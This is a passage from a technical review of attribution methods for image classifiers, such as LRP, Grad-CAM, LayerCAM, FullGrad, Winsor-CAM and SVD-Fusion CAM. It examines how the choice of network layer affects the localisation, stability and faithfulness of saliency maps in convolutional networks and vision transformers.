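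The first hidden unit of the toy network, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, shows the effect. It has inputs of 5 and 4 and a relevance of 1 to distribute:

| $\gamma$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 |
| 0.01 | 4.81 | −3.81 |
| 0.25 | 2.78 | −1.78 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 |

The scores always sum to 1, but with a small $\gamma$ they include large positive and negative values that nearly cancel. In the experiments, localisation was poor for $\gamma$ up to 0.01, particularly at the input, and good at all depths for $\gamma$ of 0.1 and above.

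Rao and colleagues say the scores are high because the signs of the final layer's scores are preserved. The good result at the input is therefore largely the final layer's good result carried back to the image, and it gives little evidence that the map reflects what the early layers do.

An experiment that changed only the last layer fits this explanation. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze the convolutional part of a ResNet-50 and trained a new classification layer on top of it. They trained this layer once with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and once with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. When the features had been learned with DINO, which needs no labels, the grid score of LRP at the input rose from 52% with cross-entropy to 92% with binary cross-entropy. For three other ways of training the features,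 it rose by 18 to 32 percentage points.

Gairola and colleagues suspect the cause is how softmax converts class scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 3 and 1 for two classes give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 13 and 11. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so training with it doesn't favour either pair. However, an attribution method that explains the raw class score has ten more units to distribute in the second case, all for evidence that counts equally for both classes. Binary cross-entropy penalises such a shift because it raises the scores of wrong classes.

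The researchers built two classification layers that give the same probabilities for every image. The grid scores of their LRP maps were 65.7% and 11.9%. Both maps could be faithful, since the two raw class scores are different functions of the image. But a user who cares about the predicted probabilities would see two very different maps for the same prediction. A localisation score therefore depends on arbitrary features of the last layer as well as on the attribution method.

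### Why Grad-CAM fails at early layers

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) used the original pointing game to study the effect of depth in a VGG16 and a ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC 2007. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at the final spatial layer, but at most other layers it scored below the 69.6% reported for pointing at the centre of the image.

They explain this with the averaging of gradients, which gives a channel the same weight in every cell. The map can then distinguish a dog from a cat only if the activations themselves do. Suppose an early channel responds to fur and has the value 3 on both animals. For the class "dog", let the gradient be 2 at the dog and −1 at the cat. With just these two cells, the scores are:

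| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation in each cell | 6 | −3 |
| Grad-CAM, with the average gradient of 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Averaging the gradient removed the information it contained about the class. At the final spatial layer, averaging removes less of this information because many channels there already respond to particular kinds of object.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of each layer to check that activations become more specific to the class with depth. The classifier's accuracy generally increased towards the end of the network. They also measured how much the average activations varied between images, which also increased, except in the last two layers of VGG16. They consider the classifier's accuracy the more reliable measure, since the variation between images also depends on the overall scale of the activations.

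The explanation predicts that methods without averaging should do better at early layers, and in their experiments these methods did. One was NormGrad, which they developed themselves. In a convolutional layer, the same weights act at every location, so the gradient of the training loss with respect to these weights is a sum with one term per location. For a layer with 1×1 filters, the size of the term at location $u$ is

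$$\lVert g_u \rVert \, \lVert x_u \rVert ,$$

where $x_u$ is the vector of activations at that location and $g_u$ is the vector of gradients. NormGrad uses this number as the score. It shows how strongly each location would change the weights in a training step on the image, which is not quite the same as how much the location contributed to the class score. Since the formula discards all signs, Rebuffi and colleagues added a selective version that keeps only positive products of gradient and activation.

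The best layer also depended on the method. Grad-CAM, Input×Gradient and selective NormGrad did best at the final spatial layer in both networks, and plain NormGrad did best somewhat earlier. On ResNet50, the plain gradient did best at the second of four blocks, which makes sense because its map is flat just before global average pooling. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same failure on GoogLeNet, where the gradient gave meaningful maps at earlier layers but not at the last one they tried. The input was the best layer only for guided backpropagation on VGG16. This variant of the gradient passes back only positive signals.

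### Sensitivity to the class

A map can highlight the object in an image and still depend little on the class it is meant to explain. Rebuffi and colleagues tested for this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each photograph, they computed one map for the class with the highest VGG16 score and another for the class with the lowest, then measured the correlation between the two maps. They wanted a correlation near zero because the lowest-scoring class is normally absent from the image.

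For guided backpropagation and Excitation Backprop, the correlation between the maps for the two classes was close to 1 at all layers, so these maps could not explain why the network preferred one class to the other. This had not been obvious from the pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues had devised for Excitation Backprop and on which the method reached 84.5% with ResNet50 at its best layer. In many photographs only one object is prominent, and any map that finds it scores a hit.

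The correlation was negative for Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned that evidence for one class is evidence against the other. If they are right, a negative correlation doesn't mean the maps are faulty, and zero may not be the ideal value. The test is most useful for detecting correlations near 1.

Excitation Backprop also helps explain why LRP succeeds. It uses the $z^+$-rule in every layer, including the last one, whereas Rao and colleagues' main LRP configuration keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers. The class enters the calculation in these last layers, so a method that discards negative contributions there loses much of what distinguishes one class from another. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, contrastive Excitation Backprop. It computes the relevance for "elephant" and for "not elephant"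 at the top of the network, subtracts the second from the first and passes the difference back. In the test by Rebuffi and colleagues, this version had the correlations closest to zero.

They also proposed a remedy that can be applied to any method: changing the network's weights by one small training step towards the class in question before computing the map. This brought the correlation closer to zero for nearly all methods. However, the resulting map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

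### A first attempt at combining layers

If late maps are specific but coarse and early maps are detailed but unspecific, combining them might produce a map that is both specific and detailed. Rebuffi and colleagues tried this by adding or multiplying the maps from different layers. They weighted the layers in four ways: equally, increasingly with depth, by the accuracy of the linear classifier at each layer, and by the spread of each layer's activations. The table shows the pointing game accuracy, in per cent, of the best single layer and the best combination.

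| Method and network | All images: single layer | All images: combination | Difficult images: single layer | Difficult images: combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, ResNet50 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 81.9 | 83.8 |
| Input×Gradient, VGG16 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet50 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 |

Input×Gradient and selective NormGrad improved in all four comparisons. Grad-CAM hardly changed on ResNet50 and became much worse on VGG16, as one would expect if its early maps contain little information about the class. Only three of the nine methods tested improved on each network when all images were included. Combining layers therefore helps when the method still works at the earlier layers, but can make results worse otherwise.

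The gains also depended on how the maps were combined and weighted. On difficult images with VGG16, multiplying the Input×Gradient maps with weights based on classifier accuracy gained 2.9 percentage points over the best single layer, while adding them with weights based on spread lost 7.2 points. The table shows the best of several combinations, so someone choosing the weights in advance might gain less.

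### Stability at the input and the final layer

Localisation scores do not measure whether a map would stay much the same after a tiny change in the image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, tested this for 12 attribution methods on four convolutional networks and one vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They made 100 copies of each image with random noise added, computed a map for each copy, and recorded whether each pixel was among the top $K$ per cent. If a pixel got the same result often enough, they certified it as important or unimportant. Otherwise they left it undecided.

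A certificate guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the pixel's majority answer under noise stays the same for every change to the image up to a certain size. In the standard setting, this limit was a Euclidean length of 0.10, which is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 0.1 in one colour value of one pixel, or of less than 0.001 in every value in the image.

All methods were more stable at the final layer than at the input. At the input, the researchers could certify almost no pixels for Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients. LRP was much more stable there, as was RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and records the class score each time. These results match the earlier finding that pixel-level gradient maps are noisy, and show that the noise also varies between nearly identical images.

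Anani and colleagues also ran the grid pointing game using only the pixels they certified as important. Grad-CAM and related methods scored below chance at the input and much better at the final layer of the convolutional networks, in line with the older results. With gradient-based methods, by contrast, the few stable pixels at the input tended to lie in the correct cell on all the convolutional networks except VGG-11, even where the full map localised poorly. Anani and colleagues suggest that certification removed misplaced positive scores. So these input-level maps contain some reliable information about location, but most of their pixels are too unstable to use.

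Stability did not guarantee localisation either. At the final layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels, yet they localised no better than chance. Their maps showed almost the same grid-like pattern for every image, so a small change to an image would hardly alter them. On ResNet-18, deleting the pixels that these maps marked still sharply reduced the model's confidence. Anani and colleagues suspect that the deleted grid pattern itself disrupted the network. This result also casts doubt on deletion as a measure of faithfulness.

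### Localisation and faithfulness

A faithful map scores lower on location tests whenever the model relies on context, as the boat classifier relied on the water. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) therefore classes the pointing game as a test of plausibility. In one of Zhang and colleagues' results, a map highlighted a faucet instead of the sink next to it. They count this as a failure and explain that the two objects often appear together. But the map was faithful if the network had learned to recognise sinks partly by their faucets.

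Choosing a method by its localisation score can make the maps less faithful by other measures. *Playing the Network Backward* introduced a generalisation of LRP with several adjustable settings and tested it on a vision transformer. With settings chosen for localisation, it scored 0.711 for attribution on the object, compared with 0.644 for the best existing method. In a removal test, which deletes pixels in the order given by the map and measures the class score, it scored 7.48, worse than the best existing method's 6.43 (lower is better). Settings chosen for the removal test narrowed the gap but did not close it. According to the paper, a more sharply focused map can leave out evidence beyond the object's outline that the network used.

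The grid pointing game partly addresses this objection. Each cell contains a whole photograph, so the water counts as correct along with the boat. Because the network classifies each photograph confidently when given that photograph alone, the correct cell must contain enough evidence for the class. The other cells contain photographs that the network confidently assigns to other classes, so they should contain little evidence for this one.

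High confidence in one class does not rule out evidence for another, because confidence depends only on differences between class scores. Suppose a photograph of a husky gives a score of 20 for "husky", 12 for "malamute", a similar breed, and about 0 for the other classes. The network's confidence in "husky" is then above 0.999, even though the photograph also contains a good deal of evidence for "malamute". If the grid also includes a malamute, a faithful map for "malamute" should mark both dogs and will lose points for marking the husky. Rao and colleagues show a similar case, in which occlusion highlighted two dogs of different breeds. They conclude that many apparent failures in the grid pointing game may show features that the network really used.

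The grid score also does not measure where the attribution lies within the correct cell. A map that colours the whole cell evenly, or marks only a patch of sky that the network did not use, can still score 1. The test uses only confidently classified photographs, so it provides little evidence about uncertain or wrong predictions, which are often the ones people most want explained.

A low grid score can therefore come from either the network or the attribution method. To separate the two causes, Rao and colleagues also built grids in which they disconnected the other photographs from the class score, so any attribution to those photographs must be wrong.

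## Combining several layers, and rules for choosing one

When Rebuffi and colleagues summed maps from several layers, the result improved only if the method still worked at the earlier layers. Later methods try to make the early maps usable, or give less weight to layers that would make the result worse. Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019) described a simple precursor in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*. They computed one map at the end of each resolution level, five in a ResNet-50, and took a weighted average because they expected the later maps to be more accurate. Their maps use only activations, so on their own they are the same for every class.

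### LayerCAM

Grad-CAM fails at early layers because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid. The method of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, weights each cell separately and uses only the positive gradients:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

In the earlier example, a fur channel had the value 3 on both a dog and a cat, and its gradient for the class "dog" was 2 on the dog and −1 on the cat. LayerCAM scores the dog 6 and the cat 0, whereas Grad-CAM gave both 1.5.

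HiResCAM's map would look the same here, since its score of −3 for the cat disappears when software displays only positive scores. The two methods differ once several channels respond in the same cell. Suppose a second channel contributes 2 at the cat. HiResCAM adds this to −3 and gets −1, but LayerCAM has already dropped the −3 and scores the cat 2. LayerCAM therefore marks any cell with some evidence for the class, even if the evidence against the class is stronger. With hundreds of channels, most active cells will have some positive gradients. This may be why LayerCAM's maps hardly changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomized the classifier head's weights.

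Jiang and colleagues merge the maps of several layers, from coarse to fine, but it is still difficult to get good maps from early layers. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) compared four depths of a ResNet and found that the Grad-CAM maps from the two earlier ones were noisier. Even a method designed for intermediate layers scored about 31% lower on localisation at the earliest depth than at the last.

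### FullGrad

FullGrad combines layers for a different reason, which is that part of the class score belongs to no pixel. In the toy network with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 3)$, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ summed to 1, and the remaining 3 came from the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that in any ReLU network the two parts together make up the class score exactly:

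$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_u b_u\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_u}.$$

The first sum is Input×Gradient. The second runs over all hidden units $u$ and credits each with its bias $b_u$ times the gradient, so in the toy network the first hidden unit receives the missing 3. The biases include the constants in batch normalisation, which Srinivas and Fleuret found are often much larger than the ordinary biases. That would help explain why Input×Gradient did so badly in the batch-normalised networks that Rao and colleagues tested.

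Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that no map of the input alone can be fully satisfactory. A linear model with $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and one bias, so $D$ scores cannot describe it completely. They prove that in general no map meets two reasonable requirements at once:

- **Completeness:** one can recover the output from the scores and the input.
- **Weak dependence:** the scores stay the same as long as the input stays in a region where the network behaves as a single linear function.

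Integrated Gradients meets the first requirement but not the second. The paper's example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. With a baseline of zero, the scores are (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The first input scores higher at (4, 4) and the second at (1.5, 1.5), although the function is $3x_1 + x_2$ at both points.

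To draw the bias terms as a picture, FullGrad uses the fact that a convolutional layer applies each bias at every position, which gives one grid of terms per channel:

$$S = \psi\big(x \odot \nabla_x f\big) + \sum_{l}\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{layer } l} \psi\big(b_c\,\nabla_{z_c} f\big).$$

Here $\odot$ means position-by-position multiplication, and $z_c$ is channel $c$ before the ReLU. The function $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and stretches the grid to the size of the image.

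The decomposition is no longer exact after $\psi$ is applied. $\psi$ removes the signs, so the toy scores of 5 and −4 count as 9 units of importance, although together they contributed 1. In the formula, $\psi$ also rescales each channel separately, so a channel with tiny terms can count as much as one with large terms. The final map again has one score per pixel, so the impossibility proof applies to it too, and Srinivas and Fleuret call it approximate. Their theory is a good argument for scoring hidden units, but a weaker one for adding those scores up in one map.

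### Winsor-CAM step by step

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, keep Grad-CAM as it is and concentrate on how much each layer should count. Their method, which appeared in print in 2026, has five steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map $L_l$ at every convolutional layer $l$ and stretch all maps to the size of the largest grid.
2. Give each layer an importance score $\Gamma_l$, the average of its Grad-CAM channel weights. Layers with a negative or zero average drop out. (A variant uses the largest channel weight instead.)
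3. Choose a percentile $p$, find the corresponding value $T$ among the positive scores, and lower every score above $T$ to $T$. Statisticians call this kind of clipping Winsorization.
4. Rescale the clipped scores to weights between 0.1 and 1.
5. Add up the maps with these weights.

The last three steps amount to

$$w_l = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\min(\Gamma_l, T) - \Gamma_{\min}}{\Gamma_{\max} - \Gamma_{\min}}, \qquad L = \sum_l w_l L_l ,$$

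where $\Gamma_{\min}$ and $\Gamma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest positive scores before clipping. For four layers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the weights are:

| $p$ | $T$ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At $p = 100$ nothing is clipped and the fourth layer dominates. At $p = 0$ the result is a plain average of the layers that did not drop out. Deep layers usually have the largest scores, so a low $p$ brings out edges and textures and a high $p$ brings out whole objects.

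The best-known result concerns DenseNet121 on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. Wall and colleagues thresholded each map to get a region and measured its overlap with the annotated object, as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Winsor-CAM reached 46.8% and final-layer Grad-CAM 39.0%. However, for every photograph, the researchers computed maps for eleven values of $p$ and kept the one that overlapped best with the annotation. They chose $p$ separately for each measure, so the best overlap and the best removal score for one photograph may come from different maps. Wall and colleagues describe this as an upper bound meant to simulate an expert who tunes $p$, though an expert looking at a new image would have no annotation to tune it with.

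They also report results for fixed values of $p$, which make a fairer comparison. The table includes two removal tests. Insertion restores pixels in the order given by the map, and a higher score is better. Deletion removes pixels in that order, and a lower score is better.

| Map (DenseNet121, correctly classified photographs) | Overlap, % | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, final layer | 39.0 | 0.623 | 0.242 |
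| FullGrad | 43.3 | 0.588 | 0.251 |
| Plain average of all Grad-CAM maps | 42.8 | 0.648 | 0.207 |
| Winsor-CAM, any fixed $p$ | 44.1 to 44.5 | 0.636 to 0.643 | 0.208 to 0.215 |
| Winsor-CAM, best $p$ for each photograph | 46.8 | 0.656 | 0.197 |

About two thirds of the gain over Grad-CAM remains when $p$ is fixed, but hardly any of that comes from clipping. With $p = 100$, which clips nothing, the overlap is 44.3%, and the best fixed value adds only 0.2 points. Most of the gain comes from averaging the layers, and the plain average did slightly better in both removal tests than clipping at any fixed $p$. FullGrad overlapped with the object more than Grad-CAM did but scored worse on insertion and deletion.

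The DenseNet121 results are also the most favourable, because Wall and colleagues selected it from six networks for performing best. It was the only one in which the plain average overlapped with the object more than the final-layer map did. In EfficientNet-B0, averaging lowered the overlap from 39.8% to 28.0%, and Winsor-CAM reached only 39.1% even with the best $p$ for each photograph. On medical images of polyps, averaging all layers of DenseNet121 lowered the overlap from 31.3% to 26.5%, but averaging only the layers of its last block raised it to 34.1%. Grad-CAM's weakness at early layers would explain these losses. Every photograph in the VOC test contained objects of only one class, so a map could score well by finding the object without distinguishing between classes.

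### One prediction with many maps

Wall and colleagues regard the adjustable $p$ as an advantage, and suggest that a radiologist might prefer a high value and a developer a low one. But it is a problem for faithfulness, because the network made its prediction through one calculation, which does not depend on $p$. The differences between the maps come from the user's setting, so they give no information about the model.

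A map from a single layer shows the evidence at one level of abstraction and explains the part of the network after that layer, but a weighted sum of such maps doesn't explain any particular part. Layers work one after another, so the same evidence passes through many of them, and the sum counts it again each time. If the scores at each of ten layers added up to the class score, the ten maps together would add up to ten times that score. FullGrad's decomposition avoids this double counting, at least before $\psi$, because the biases of different layers are separate contributions.

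A user who adjusts $p$ until the map looks right is selecting for plausibility. Someone examining the boat classifier that relied on water could adjust $p$ until the map highlighted the hull, then conclude that the classifier recognised boats properly. Fixing $p$ before looking at any map prevents this. Alternatively, the user can show maps for the whole range of $p$, since a region that stands out in all of them does not depend on the choice of $p$.

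### Between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

SVD-Fusion CAM, the method of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, combines only two layers but takes more care over the map at each one. It arranges the gradients at a layer in a matrix $G$, with one row per cell and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces every column with its average, and HiResCAM uses $G$ unchanged. SVD-Fusion CAM uses an approximation from a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. It keeps the $k$ largest:

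$$\hat G = \sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j \hat G_{pj}\, A_{pj}\Big).$$

Here $p$ is a cell and $j$ is a channel. Each pattern combines a distribution over cells, $u_i$, with a distribution over channels, $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's size. With $k = 1$, all channels have the same spatial pattern and differ only in its strength.

A layer with two cells, two channels and all activations equal to 1 shows the effect. The first channel's gradient is 3 in the left cell and 0 in the right, and the second's is 0 in the left and 1 in the right.

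| Method | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 2 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, $k = 1$ | 3 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 3 | 1 |

If the rest of the network is a weighted sum without a bias, the class score is 4 and HiResCAM's scores are exactly right. Grad-CAM spreads the evidence evenly over both cells. SVD-Fusion CAM produces the most concentrated map, but it omits a contribution that the network used.

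This also held in the experiments, which used brain scans with annotated tumours and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. At the final layer, the largest pattern accounted for only 30 to 35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values), and the five largest for 63 to 69%. The method discarded much of the gradient, yet it localised better than HiResCAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that no other approximation with $k$ patterns has a smaller bound on its error in predicting how small changes in the activations affect the class score, but HiResCAM's error on this measure is zero. They acknowledge that choosing $k$ gives up some of this accuracy in return for a more concentrated map, so the better localisation is not evidence of greater faithfulness.

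### Counting the cells that a target covers

The paper's second contribution is a rule for choosing layers. If a target covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image, it covers about

$$n = \rho H W$$

cells of a layer whose grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns. A map has one value per cell, so it cannot show where something lies within a cell. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target needs about four cells. If the final layer provides fewer, they add a layer with a finer grid. A target that covers 3% of the image gets $0.03 \times 49 \approx 1.5$ cells on a 7×7 grid, which is too few, and $0.03 \times 196 \approx 5.9$ cells on a 14×14 grid, which is enough.

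They recommend using at most one layer per grid size, the deepest. The grid shrinks at only a few points in a typical network, so the last several layers may all have the same resolution, and averaging them would add no detail.

The number four comes from a geometric argument about the pointing game. After bilinear upsampling, the highest point of a map lies at the centre of a cell, so the target must contain that centre to score a hit, and a small target may fall between centres. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that a target should be at least two cells wide and two cells high, because a stretch of two cells always contains a centre. But the centres are one cell apart, so a stretch of one cell always contains one too. The two-cell minimum ensures that the target contains at least one whole cell. That is a sensible requirement, but it is stricter than a hit requires, so the threshold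 rests mainly on the measurements.

### Measured gains from a second layer

The researchers combined the 7×7 final grid with a 28×28 grid for the photographs, and an 8×8 grid with a 30×30 grid for the brain scans. They chose these layers, their weights and $k$ using localisation scores on separate images. They gave the finer layer half the weight for the brain scans, where the tumours are small, and a third for the photographs, where objects cover 44% of the image on average.

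The gain was much larger for small objects. In the photographs, adding the finer layer raised the pointing game score by 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the image, and by 1.0 point for those covering more than 35%. The share of the map on the object and the overlap with it improved only for small objects. Both measures worsened for larger objects, and the change from gain to loss came at an average object size between 6.7% and 9.3% of the image, or 3.3 to 4.5 cells. This fits the predicted threshold of four cells, but the prediction was about the pointing game, which improved at all sizes and shows no threshold.

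Adding the second layer helped only when each cell had its own weight. When the researchers fused the same layers with one weight per channel, the pointing game score on the tumours fell by 1.8 points, whereas it rose by 17.5 points with SVD-Fusion CAM. Rebuffi and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference between Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient when they combined layers.

The removal tests, on 180 images from each dataset, are much less favourable:

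| Map | Tumours: pointing game, % | Tumours: deletion | Tumours: insertion | Photographs: pointing game, % | Photographs: deletion | Photographs: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3 | 0.510 | 0.847 | 94.7 | 0.349 | 0.848 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, final layer | 25.8 | 0.453 | 0.845 | 91.2 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4 | 0.442 | 0.840 | 91.4 | 0.341 | 0.854 |
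| Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 0.465 | 0.823 | 89.0 | 0.361 | 0.837 |

On the tumour images, adding the second layer greatly improved the pointing game score, barely changed the insertion score and clearly worsened the deletion score. HiResCAM had the best average score in both removal tests on the photographs, although its lead over SVD-Fusion CAM in insertion was not statistically significant.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues blame the deletion test. They argue that with a finely structured map, the test removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one connected patch, and that a brain scan with missing tissue is unlike the images the network was trained on. They may be right, but insertion also uses artificial images, and they rely on it as evidence that the method is faithful. The deletion result could equally mean that the fused map gives high ranks to some pixels that have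 little effect on the model's output, and these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

### Target size and the model's evidence

A more basic limitation of the cell-counting rule is that the fraction $\rho$ describes the object a person wants to find. The rule therefore identifies a layer that could show this object, but not necessarily the layer that best shows what the model used, because the model's evidence may be larger or smaller than the object.

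The rule uses the size of the object, which may differ from the size of the evidence the model relies on. Suppose that in a horse photograph with the copyright tag, the horse covers 40% of the image and the tag 1%. On a 7×7 grid the horse covers about 20 cells, so the final layer satisfies the rule. But the tag covers only half a cell, and a map from that layer may not show that the tag, rather than the grass around it, produced the prediction. For a boat that covers 3% of the image, the rule requires a finer grid, even if the classifier relies on water that fills half the picture. Applying the rule to the evidence instead would require knowing its size before making the map, but the map is needed to find the evidence.

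The tumour results also show that a map can miss a region even when its layer is fine enough to resolve it. Pituitary tumours cover only 0.9 cells of the 8×8 grid, and the final-layer map peaked inside them in 7.3% of cases. On the 30×30 grid they cover 12.7 cells, far more than the rule requires, but the fused map still missed almost three quarters of them. Two other tumour types, gliomas and meningiomas, cover similar numbers of cells (2.5 and 3.0). Yet the maps were 4.2 times as concentrated on a typical meningioma as an even map would be, and only 1.7 times as concentrated on a typical glioma. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise gliomas partly by swelling in the surrounding tissue, outside the annotated area. If so, a faithful map should score badly on gliomas. They therefore describe the cell count as an upper limit on precision, not a prediction of it.

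Even this limit is generous, because it assumes each cell measures its own patch. A square target that covers 3% of a 224-pixel image is about 39 pixels wide and has the area of nearly six cells in VGG-16's 14×14 grid. By Kim and colleagues' fit for that grid, even a cell centred on the target would have only about a fifth of its sensitivity inside the target, so all of these cells respond mostly to the surroundings.

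### The final layer, the input or a mixture

Attribution is best justified at the final spatial layer, because the remaining calculation is short and, in many networks, most methods agree on it. There are also no layers to select or weights to tune. But the map leaves most of the network unexplained and has very few values before it is enlarged. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, point out that when a 7×7 map is enlarged to 224×224 pixels, interpolation produces 99.9% of the values.

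Jalwana and colleagues use only the final layer because earlier layers respond too little to the class and because finding a good combination of layers would require a search. To get a finer map, they enlarge the image instead. They run the network on copies up to about 1,000 pixels wide, discard any copy that changes the prediction, and average the activations and gradients before multiplying them cell by cell. At that size, the final grid of a ResNet grows from 7×7 to about 31×31, so a target that covers 3% of the image gets 29 cells instead of 1.5. They report up to 27.5% fewer errors in the pointing game. However, the receptive field does not grow with the image, so each cell covers a smaller part of the object. The map therefore describes an average over several calculations, most of which the network performed on enlarged copies of the image.

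Only a map of the input covers the whole network, and it requires no assumption about which pixels a cell represents. This makes it a good starting point for finding out whether a small tag or a few pixels of texture drove the prediction. However, input maps are noisy, and smoothing reduces the noise but also removes some of the fine detail that was the reason for using the input.

Mixtures of layers are most useful for small targets, provided that the method weights each cell separately. But they add choices of layers and weights, and both Winsor-CAM and SVD-Fusion CAM achieved their best results by using annotations to help make such choices. Choosing this way favours maps that agree with the annotator, even when the model relied on something else. A user who needs the finer detail can instead show the maps from two layers side by side, so that each map still describes one specific layer.

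## Layer choice in transformers

Upsampling assumes that each cell represents the pixels beneath it. This is roughly true in convolutional networks but less so in transformers, where every position can draw on every other from the first layer onwards. A position in a late layer may hold information from anywhere in the image, so its score is harder to assign to a specific region.

### Patches, tokens and attention

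A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector called a token. ViT-B/16, a common model with 12 layers, uses patches of 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image gives 14×14 = 196 patch tokens. The model adds a vector encoding the patch's position to each token. It also includes an extra token, the CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information from the others. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS token.

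Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Token $i$ assigns a weight $A_{ij}$ to every token $j$, with the weights summing to 1, and adds a weighted average to its own vector:

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $v_j$, the value of token $j$, is a vector that the layer computes from that token. The formula leaves out some rescaling, and a real layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. A small network, the MLP, then processes each token separately.

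Suppose the token for a patch of sky gives 80% of its attention to a bird elsewhere in the picture. An attribution method may correctly give that token a high score in the next layer, but much of that score is due to the bird, so a map that colours the sky would mislead the viewer.

The term $x_i$ counteracts this because each token keeps its old content and adds to it. Trained models seem to mix tokens gradually. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined thousands of learned features across all layers of three vision transformers. In the first layer, a detector for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner fell neatly within a patch. Position features responded to particular rows, columns or patches in early layers but became more diffuse in deeper ones, probably because attention had mixed the positions. Late tokens therefore retain some connection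 to their patches, though these observations don't measure how much of a given token came from elsewhere.

### Reshaping tokens into a grid

To use Grad-CAM on a transformer, people usually discard the CLS token, arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14×14 grid and treat the entries of each token's vector as channels. The original formula then runs without errors, but the map can be blank if the formula is applied to the output of the last layer. The classifier uses only the CLS token, so the patch tokens in that output cannot affect the class score, and their gradients are zero.

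The pytorch-grad-cam library takes its tokens from the normalisation step just before the last layer's attention, where the patch tokens can still pass information to the CLS token. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) applies the classifier's weights directly to each final patch token instead of using gradients. A model that classifies from the CLS token never performs this calculation. The map shows how the classifier would score each patch token, which may differ from how the patch influenced the prediction.

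Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places within a transformer layer where a map could be taken and two ways to weight the channels, using the gradients of the patch tokens or the gradient of the CLS token. Across the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, this gives 144 combinations. They computed the maps for a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the dog. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer.

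Few papers report which map they show. Among 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers, Wall and colleagues found only 26 that justified their adaptation or explicitly followed a paper that had justified its own. Another 101 cited only the original method or other methods for convolutional networks. A researcher can therefore try many maps and publish the most convincing one as Grad-CAM without readers being able to tell.

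Swin, a hierarchical transformer, has no CLS token. It merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper, much as a convolutional network shrinks its grid, and averages the final grid before classifying. All final positions therefore contribute directly to the class score, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree on this grid, as they do just before global average pooling in a convolutional network. However, the positions have already exchanged information in earlier layers.

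### Background patches that hold global information

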